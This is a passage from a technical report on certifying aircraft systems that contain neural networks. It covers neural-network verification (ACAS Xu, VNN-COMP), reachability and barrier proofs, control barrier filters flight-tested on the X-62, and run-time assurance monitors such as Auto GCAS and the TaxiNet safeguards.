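Model checking still requires the testing described in the last section, because it correctly combines the failure probabilities of 0.001 per easy encounter and 0.01 per hard one but doesn't establish them. Demonstrating at 95% confidence that the true probabilities are no higher would take 2,995 easy encounters and 299 hard ones, all without a failure.

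*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of applications. Researchers have compared two airbag designs against safety standards, and have combined pacemaker designs with probabilistic models of the heart to calculate how likely the device is to work correctly. An analysis of the Bluetooth protocol used models with more than 10¹⁰ states. According to the survey, the calculation can still require a lot of computation if the probabilities are very low or the system has many components, and both are true of an airliner. The guarantees cover only the events in the model, although *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes them as covering all possible events in the system. If the model contains only other aircraft, the guarantee does not apply when the aircraft meets a flock of birds.

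Engineers can use the same mathematics for synthesis. If the aircraft makes the open choice instead of its surroundings, the program looks for the option that makes failure least likely. Engineers used this method to design ACAS X, a family of systems that tell aircraft how to avoid mid-air collisions. It produced a huge table of scores for the possible manoeuvres in each situation. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Because the networks only approximate the table, somebody had to check that they never gave dangerous advice.

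### How to prove something about a neural network

The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output must have throughout that region. A tool then tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

A network with one input, *x*, and two neurons shows how this works. The first neuron applies the ReLU function, which outputs *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise. The second applies the same function to −*x*, and the network adds the two results. Suppose the input region is −1 to 1 and the required property is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

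One approach, bound propagation, carries ranges through the network layer by layer. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never active together, but the calculation doesn't account for this, so its bound is too loose to prove the property. The tool can fix this by splitting the region at zero. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1. The same reasoning covers the other half, which completes the proof.

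A constraint solver instead searches for a violation, in this case an *x* between −1 and 1 that gives an output above 1.5. Once the solver has fixed which neurons are active, the network is linear, and standard methods can find such an *x* or show that none exists. The property holds if no pattern of active neurons allows a violation. Otherwise, the solver returns the *x* it found, and an engineer can run it through the network to confirm the violation.

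The number of possible patterns of active and inactive neurons doubles with every neuron, so 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver avoids checking most of the patterns. It lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It considers the active and inactive cases separately only for a neuron it has repaired five times. Doing this for about 10% of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

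### The ACAS Xu proofs

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that such tests cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points. They used Reluplex to check ten properties, including these:

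| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 | 4.6 days for the proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
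| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, after a "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network checked | 11 hours |

The last violation was a real fault. The network's output did not match the table it was supposed to imitate, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the third row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may advise a turning aircraft to keep turning even if the intruder is far away. The fault there was in the property, so engineers have to validate the properties too.

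### Speed and size in 2026

Researchers now compare their neural network verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools.

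The ten ACAS Xu properties now yield 186 test cases, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them in 2026, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 cases. In 2017, the 41 proofs in the second row of the table took an average of 2.7 hours each. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since the leading tools now use graphics processors.

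Tools can also handle much larger networks, but a network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some covered changes to only one pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the team that chose these cases had removed the easy ones.

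Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. It may be better at transformers, but the test can't establish that. The team had also removed most cases with known violations, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would probably not have been caught. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

The competition's organisers marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A certification authority would need more than a clean competition record to trust a verifier. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce proofs, presumably so that a separate program can check them.

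Rounding is a further problem because many tools' proofs are based on exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. A proof that only just succeeds may not hold on the aircraft's own computer. The organisers had to specify one software version and one processor type so that borderline violations would count the same way each time. An engineer could allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than required.

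These tools also make possible a new performance criterion called certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. One network in the 2026 report classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A developer could set a pass limit for certified accuracy, but it is measured on a sample of images, so the sampling problems described in the last section would still apply.

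Results were worse for three networks that recognise traffic signs, a task that matters for driverless cars. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. The winning tool found altered images that changed the network's answer in 36 cases, and the other nine remained unresolved.

### Does correct advice prevent a collision?

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one decision at a time. A proof that the network will advise a turn when the intruder is straight ahead does not show that the aircraft will miss the intruder. The network issues a new advisory every second, and the result depends on how the aircraft moves in between. To prove that the aircraft will miss, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the aircraft and the aircraft's new position becomes the network's next input.

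Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether a neural network that orders aircraft manoeuvres was safe by working backwards from unsafe states. They started with every state in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and had no vertical separation. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the network would have ordered the manoeuvre that led there. They repeated this step until either no earlier positions remained, which would prove that part of the system safe, or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

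To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so they only had to run the network on a finite number of inputs. If the rounded system failed, they made the grid finer and tried again. The method works for a network of any size, but only if it has few input variables, which excludes networks that take camera images.

Bak and Tran found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, led to a near mid-air collision. They had assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Failure under these assumptions is strong evidence that the system is unsafe, because it should at least cope with the easiest conditions. Even a proof of safety would have been weak evidence about real encounters, where intruders turn and sensors are noisy. The networks had nevertheless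 passed many of the 2017 checks.

### Following every possible path forwards

Forward reachability analysis starts with the set of all possible initial states. The tool calculates bounds on the network's output for that set, uses the aircraft's equations to find every state the aircraft could reach by the next step, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed.

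The sets are usually a little too large, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose a controller halves an error at every step, so the new error is *x* − 0.5*x*. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, the new error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds *x* and 0.5*x* as if they were independent gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. Better tools track the dependence between such terms or split the initial set into smaller pieces.

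*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, making them much smaller than the largest networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The tools could solve nearly the same problems as in 2025, although one had become several times faster on some of them. One tool took 33 seconds to prove that a small four-rotor aircraft would reach its target height and stay there during a five-second flight, and another took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only when the range of starting positions and speeds was cut to a hundredth of its original width. No tool fully solved a spacecraft docking problem, even though simulations suggested that the controller was safe.

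One of the problems involves VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. It must be more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot obeys every advisory but may choose among up to three accelerations, with no probabilities attached, so this is an open choice in the formal sense. Two tools analysed two simple rules for making that choice, and their results agreed:

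| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always takes the middle option | Pilot always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Some of the failures were unavoidable, whatever the network advised. The strongest acceleration that the problem allows is a third of gravity. At that rate, an aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second drops another 38 feet before it levels off, so if it starts 129 feet above the intruder, it will come within 100 feet. An aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second will also come within 100 feet, but only just. At 22.5 feet per second, an immediate strong climb would have kept the aircraft clear, so only that result is evidence about the quality of the network's advice.

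The proofs in the right-hand column are also less complete than they look. A pilot with three options per second could follow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences in ten seconds, and the original requirement covers all of them. Moving closer at every step may not be the most dangerous sequence, because each choice also affects which advisory comes next.

### Barriers that hold indefinitely

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, such as ten seconds, but a barrier certificate can cover an unlimited one. Engineers look for a boundary that encloses all the initial states and no unsafe ones. They then prove that the system can never cross it from the inside, which doesn't require working out which path the system will take.

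Proving that a system stays within fixed limits is particularly useful for a controller that adapts. In a simple model of a pitch controller, the pitch rate *x* changes according to *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + *r*, where *k* is the learned gain and *r* is the pilot's command. Suppose the adaptation rule keeps *k* between 1.5 and 3.0, and the pilot never commands more than 3 degrees per second in either direction. At *x* = 6, (1 − *k*)*x* is at most −3 and *r* is at most 3, so *x*′ cannot be positive and the pitch rate cannot rise further. The same argument shows that it cannot fall below −6. An aircraft that starts within these limits therefore stays within them.

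The proof holds for any gain in the range, even one that changes from moment to moment, so for this one property it covers everything the controller could learn. Because it covers every gain, it gives a looser limit on the pitch rate, 6 degrees per second instead of the 3 that the same argument would give with *k* fixed at 2.

This proof, like a Lyapunov stability proof, depends on the model of the aircraft. If damage made the aircraft more unstable, so that *x*′ = (3 − *k*)*x* + *r*, even the highest permitted gain would not stop the pitch rate from rising at the boundary.

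For a more complicated system, engineers can train a second neural network to act as the barrier and use a network verifier to check it. The 2026 competition included 12 such cases, for control systems described by two to six variables. The tools had to check, for every state within fixed bounds, that the barrier excluded all unsafe states and that the system could not cross it. Three tools solved all 12 cases, proving six barriers valid and finding violations in the other six. Describing an airliner takes many more than six variables, and Ladner and colleagues give no results at that scale.

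### What counts as a runway?

All these proofs require a property that engineers can write as a formula. They can write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but not for the network that finds the runway centreline, because nobody can specify in pixels what a runway looks like. A verifier therefore can't prove that the network's error is at most one metre whenever the image shows a runway.

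Researchers often prove something narrower, such as that the network's answer stays the same for every image close to a given one. If each of the 10,000 pixels in the runway image can be up to one grey level lighter or darker, a single proof covers more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ images, though to a person they would all look like the original. The proof doesn't cover images with a shadow or a wet patch, which change many pixels by much more than one level. It also doesn't show that the answer for the original image was right.

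A region can instead represent a physical change, such as a movement of the camera. In one set of cases in the 2026 competition, the best tools proved that 93 of 100 image classifications would stay the same under a tiny camera movement, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a landing aircraft moves much further than that between frames.

A third approach places an image generator in front of the network. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers trained a generator to produce the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two values representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then treat the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs. These inputs have a physical meaning, so engineers can state useful properties, such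 as a limit on the steering command at a given distance from the centreline. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 test cases for this combined network. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may leave out conditions missing from the training data, such as a wet taxiway at dusk.

### When the weights change

A proof about a network applies only to the weights that the tool analysed. In the two-neuron example, the output never exceeds 1. If further training made the network multiply each neuron's result by 1.6 before adding the two, an input of 1 would give an output of 1.6, which breaks the limit of 1.5, and the old proof would not show this.

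Re-verifying a network after a planned update is now mostly a matter of computing time. If developers retrained the ACAS Xu networks to correct the fault that Reluplex found, they would have to repeat all the proofs for the networks they changed. Even if all 186 cases took the full 116 seconds, this would take about six hours. A network that learns in flight is harder to re-verify, because the proofs would have to run during use and the weights may change again before they finish.

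The pitch controller avoids this problem because it has only one learned setting, and engineers can prove a property for its whole range in advance. They could in principle do the same for a network by giving each weight a range, and at least one competition tool, NNV, can analyse networks whose weights vary. But ranges wide enough to allow useful learning may be too wide for any useful proof, because small shifts in many weights add up. If each of the 10,000 inputs to a neuron in the runway network lies between 0 and 1, and each weight may shift by 0.01, the neuron's total may shift by as much as 100.

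## How can a system be designed to stay within its bounds?

The proofs in the last section apply to a finished design. Engineers can also start from the criterion and design a system to meet it, which is called synthesis. They can compute a policy directly from the criterion, restrict what a learning controller may do, or add a monitor that switches to a simpler controller. The last two methods do not require a proof about the learned component itself, which makes them attractive when that component is a large neural network.

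### Computing a policy from the requirement

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to land, and the crosswind is strong on 10% of attempts, independently of earlier attempts. A landing fails with probability 0.01 in a strong crosswind and 0.0001 otherwise. The aircraft can go around and try again, but each go-around uses fuel and has a 0.0005 probability of failure. The probability of failure must be at most 0.0002 per flight.

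A program can model this as a Markov decision process and work backwards, choosing the least risky action in each state. On the last attempt the fuel allows, the aircraft has to land, and the average failure probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. If one go-around is still possible and the crosswind is strong, landing has a risk of 0.01 and going around has a total risk of about 0.0016, so the policy is to go around.

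| Go-arounds the fuel allows | Failure probability under the best policy | Limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00109 | Missed |
| 1 | 0.00025 | Missed |
| 2 | 0.00017 | Met |

The calculation produces a policy and a minimum fuel reserve. But if a strong crosswind always lasts through all three attempts, the policy has a failure probability of 0.00119, slightly higher than that of never going around.

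Engineers can write requirements about order and timing in temporal logic. One example comes from TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and then stay within that distance. A synthesis program can handle such a requirement by including the elapsed time in the state, so that the policy can differ at two seconds and at nine.

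If the system has a learned component, the program also needs a model of that component's mistakes. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced TaxiNet's camera and network with a table of probabilities estimated from 11,108 test images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network classified its heading correctly 67.5% of the time. The team had earlier used the same idea in DeepDECS to synthesise controllers with safety guarantees. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed the images in service would come from the same distribution as the test images.

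### Restricting a controller that learns

A shield uses the same kind of calculation but leaves most of the choice to the learning controller. It blocks any action whose risk would be too high even if the aircraft acted as safely as possible afterwards. In the landing example, a shield with a limit of 0.002 would block a landing in a strong crosswind while a go-around was still possible. On the last attempt, the shield would have no action left to permit, so the designers would also have to specify what the aircraft does then.

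For continuous motion, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a quantity *h* that is zero or more in every safe state and negative outside. Unlike a barrier certificate, which proves something about a finished controller, it limits the controller's commands as they arrive. Every command must satisfy

*h*′ ≥ −α*h*

where *h*′ is the rate of change of *h* and α is a positive constant. This means that *h* may shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and can't become negative.

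Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at speed *v* towards a parked vehicle at distance *d*, and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, so the engineers choose *h* = *d* − *v*²/4. If *u* is the commanded acceleration, then *h*′ = −*v* − *vu*/2, and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ 2(α*h*/*v* − 1)

At 10 metres per second, with α = 0.5, the limits are:

| Distance (metres) | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | Effect |
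|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 5.5 | None in practice |
| 45 | 20 | 0 | The aircraft may not speed up |
| 35 | 10 | −1 | It must brake at half strength or more |
| 25 | 0 | −2 | It must brake fully |

If the learning controller commands more than the permitted acceleration, the filter reduces the command to the limit. Otherwise it changes nothing. With α = 1 the aircraft could hold its speed until it was 35 metres away, but would then have to brake more abruptly. The distance alone would not work as *h*, because *h*′ would be −*v*. That doesn't contain *u*, so the inequality would not determine when to brake.

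The limit holds whatever the controller has learned, so nobody has to predict the controller's behaviour, but it does depend on the braking assumed. On a wet surface that halves the braking, the aircraft needs 50 metres to stop from this speed, and the filter would act too late. Designers therefore have to assume the worst braking in the operational design domain.

### A filter on a fighter aircraft

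In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024, they worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16.

An aircraft has too many state variables for anyone to find *h* by hand as in the braking example. Guardrails instead uses a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state. Roughly speaking, *h* is the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path, provided that the turn also ends safely. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

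command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

Far from any limit, λ is nearly zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant β determines how close to the edge the pilot can get while keeping most of the control.

The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a virtual fence. The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights and stayed within its altitude and position limits, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. For that limit, the filter only capped the command, and the aircraft's response overshot in a way the simplified model did not predict. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the cap or modelling the response better.

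When a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor. A steeper change in λ could reduce the bobbing, but would leave the pilot less control near the limit. The tests are good evidence that the method can run on a real aircraft, but they don't show that its failure rate is low. Even if the 14 test points had been random samples of service conditions, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability was at most 19%.

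### Switching to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance is the broader name for designs in which a trusted monitor can intervene during operation. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes filters that adjust a command gradually from the Simplex architecture, which switches completely from the main controller to a backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex in 2001. The main controller can be as complex as its designers like, while the monitor, the switch and the backup have to be simple enough to verify.

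The monitor must switch to the backup while recovery is still possible. Engineers first work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits. Waiting until the aircraft reaches the edge of this set is too late, because the main controller stays in charge until the monitor has detected the problem and the backup has taken effect. The monitor must therefore switch unless the aircraft is certain to stay in the set, whatever the main controller does, throughout that delay, which includes the time until the next check.

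Suppose the taxiing aircraft has no filter, only a monitor that can apply the brakes. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and takes 0.4 seconds to detect a problem, and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to work. During that total delay of 1 second, the main controller might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The aircraft would cover 10.5 metres and reach 11 metres per second, from which it needs 30.25 metres to stop. If the measured distance may be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor has to apply the brakes when that distance is about 44 metres.

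| Conditions | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| No delay and no measurement error | 25 metres |
| 1 second of delay, 3 metres of error | 44 metres |
| 2 seconds of delay, 3 metres of error | 61 metres |
| 1 second of delay, 3 metres of error, half the braking | 74 metres |

A slow monitor or a weak backup therefore reduces the space in which the main controller may operate. If the backup is a person, the delay includes human reaction time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a monitor for test flights that has to predict a violation early enough for the pilot to abort the manoeuvre. The monitor is calibrated beforehand on simulated flights, so it doesn't have to simulate the aircraft's future in the air.

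ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this kind of architecture, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It covers unmanned aircraft with complex functions, which may be learned components. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the two versions the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. The paper also describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks.

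*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the avionics company Collins Aerospace applied the standard. A monitor can examine a learned component's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or check the aircraft's state directly, such as whether it is still on the runway. According to Cofer, the goal was for the FAA to accept that, with such an architecture, developers could change the complex function after certification without recertifying the aircraft.

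### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises fighter pilots rather than a learned component. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

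The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground. According to AFRL, it starts the recovery at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second would lose roughly 135 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, plus 100 metres for every second it spent rolling level first.

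The designers had two conflicting requirements. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat aircraft organisation, says that the system must prevent ground collisions but activate only when necessary. The system therefore waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying.

*AFRL's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that automatic intervention works in service, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of dangerous dives the system failed to stop.

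Auto GCAS has advantages that many learned systems would lack. The terrain does not move, the map does not depend on what the pilot can see, and pulling up is nearly always a safe response. It may also suit civil aircraft, as an FAA-sponsored report concluded that it can be integrated on small general aviation aeroplanes.

### A learned taxiing system with monitors

TaxiNet illustrates the failures that run-time assurance has to handle when the complex function is a neural network. Fremont and colleagues first tested it without monitors in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, varying the weather, time of day and starting position, which was up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

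Dim morning light, the aircraft's own shadow and runway intersections all caused errors in the network's position estimates. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of those estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the steering controller was not at fault. Retraining on more varied images helped a great deal. The best general retraining raised the success rate to 83% and cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6%, which is still about one run in 170.

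Collins put monitors around the network instead of relying on it to be right. Three of them estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline by conventional means:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
- The computer-vision monitor looks for the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and takes over if the other two are unavailable.

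A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, then commands it to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary halts. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

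To test the design, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and the aircraft stayed safe. *DARPA's Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), from the US defence research agency that funded the work, also describes tests on a small aircraft. In these, methods from Collins and its partners detected and avoided an obstacle, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera.

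These results show that the architecture can catch gross errors by a learned component. Neither account gives the number of runs, missed failures or needless stops, so the monitors' reliability cannot be estimated from them.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a different monitor, which checks the network's internal activity for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Of the 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed. The network classified the heading correctly on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images, and the modelled probability of leaving the taxiway fell.

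The improvement is modest. The published counts imply that the check rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading class and missed the other 2,190. It also rejected 840 images that the network had classified correctly. The test is harsh because some of the misses may be small errors near the boundary between two classes, which the check was not designed to find.

The calculated probability of aborting is also too low. The model treats successive images as independent, so the chance of ten failed checks in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if low sun causes one image to fail, it will probably cause the next nine to fail too.

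### Independent failures and shared causes

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the cause of the failure, and the backup always works, undetected failures occur at 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. This rate would just meet the FAA's limit for failures it classes as hazardous.

Now suppose that 1% of the component's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog in front of a camera that both use. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest:

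10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The rate is 11 times higher, almost entirely because of shared causes. Making the monitor ten times better at detecting the other failures would reduce the rate only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Reducing the shared causes from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The usual defence is to build the monitor differently from the component. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear power, where the main concern is software faults that affect every identical copy, and the established answer is to use diverse designs. The Collins monitors use different sensors and methods but are not completely independent. The vision estimate sometimes resets the GPS position, and either estimate can set the inertial monitor's starting point, so one bad vision estimate could affect all three.

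Testing the monitor is difficult too. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one failure in 1,000, testers need it to detect 2,995 independent failures without a miss. A component that fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour would take about 30 million hours to produce that many. Engineers therefore have to create failures, as Collins did with its badly trained networks, and the result applies to service only if the artificial failures resemble real ones. The test will also omit any shared cause that nobody has thought of.

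### The cost of needless switching

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose it checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, which is 0.036 false alarms per hour, or about 360 for every real failure of the component. If each false alarm causes an emergency stop on an active runway, and one stop in 10,000 leads to an accident, needless stops cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. This is more than three times the rate of undetected failures in the example with a shared cause, though the aircraft is still much safer with the monitor than without it.

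*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) warns that false alarms can destabilise a system that would otherwise have remained safe and stable. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring a clear margin before the main controller regains control, so that the system does not switch back and forth.

Better prediction can also help. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares monitors on simulated drives with a faulty planner. A monitor that reacted to the current state of the mission triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, while one that predicted the vehicle's future safety triggered fewer than three. The two monitors checked for different problems, so prediction may not explain the whole difference.

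Engineers can also treat the switching rule as a policy to optimise. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) used a learning algorithm to decide when to switch, and it consistently outperformed a rule designed by hand. However, this makes the switch itself a learned component, and the architecture depends on the switch being simple enough to verify.

### Can the monitor be simpler than the component?

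If a simple monitor could reliably locate the centreline, it could steer the aircraft and the network would be unnecessary. Cofer raised this problem himself, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

For taxiing, this is possible partly because the monitor has an easier task than the network. The network has to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but the monitor only has to keep it on the taxiway, which in Boeing's requirement extends 8 metres to either side. A GPS estimate with an error of 3 metres would be too inaccurate for the network's task but adequate for much of the monitor's.

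A monitor may not need a second sensor. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to derive such a monitor automatically for TaxiNet. The method assumes that the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, then calculates which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft on the taxiway. This works because the estimates determine the steering commands, and in the model each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way. The most detailed version took only 82 seconds to compute.

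A monitor that receives only position estimates has to be more restrictive than one that also has the true position, and for some systems no monitor can work from estimates alone. Real aircraft also slip and drift in the wind, so their position becomes less certain with every command.

The objection is much stronger when only the network can perceive the danger. If a driverless car's network overlooks a pedestrian, a monitor that receives only the network's list of objects cannot detect the mistake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that learned components should report when they are uncertain or working outside their intended conditions, so that a Simplex-style backup can take over. This would help if the reports were reliable, but *GURU* points out that a network's uncertainty estimates get worse when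 conditions change, which is when they are most needed.

The other half of the objection is that there may be no safe fallback. An airborne aircraft cannot stop as a taxiing one usually can. Handing control to the pilot is not always safe either. The National Research Council committee noted that autopilots disengage when something fails, which can suddenly demand more of the crew than is reasonable.

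Some airborne functions do have a workable backup. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional planner each produce a plan for avoiding another aircraft. The monitor predicts the result of both plans and selects one. Collins also tried it with a deliberately defective network. The other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio, so this monitor does not have to recognise anything in an image. Ancel (2024) reports that NASA has also flight-tested on-board functions that detect hazards and command a manoeuvre in response.

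The approach therefore suits limits that other sensors can measure, such as height, speed and position. The committee expected that a geofencing system, which keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area, would probably need certification even if the aircraft's other systems were not certified. For a network that guides a landing, the backup is a go-around. The monitor has to detect an error before the aircraft is too low to climb away safely, and the aircraft needs enough fuel for another attempt and a way to land that does not depend on the same network.

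## How can the bounds be kept when the system changes after approval?

Tests and proofs completed before approval describe the system as it was then. Airliners stay in service for decades while their software, sensors, crews and destinations change. The National Research Council committee wanted bounds that hold over the whole life cycle, so developers need to know which evidence each change invalidates and how to replace it.

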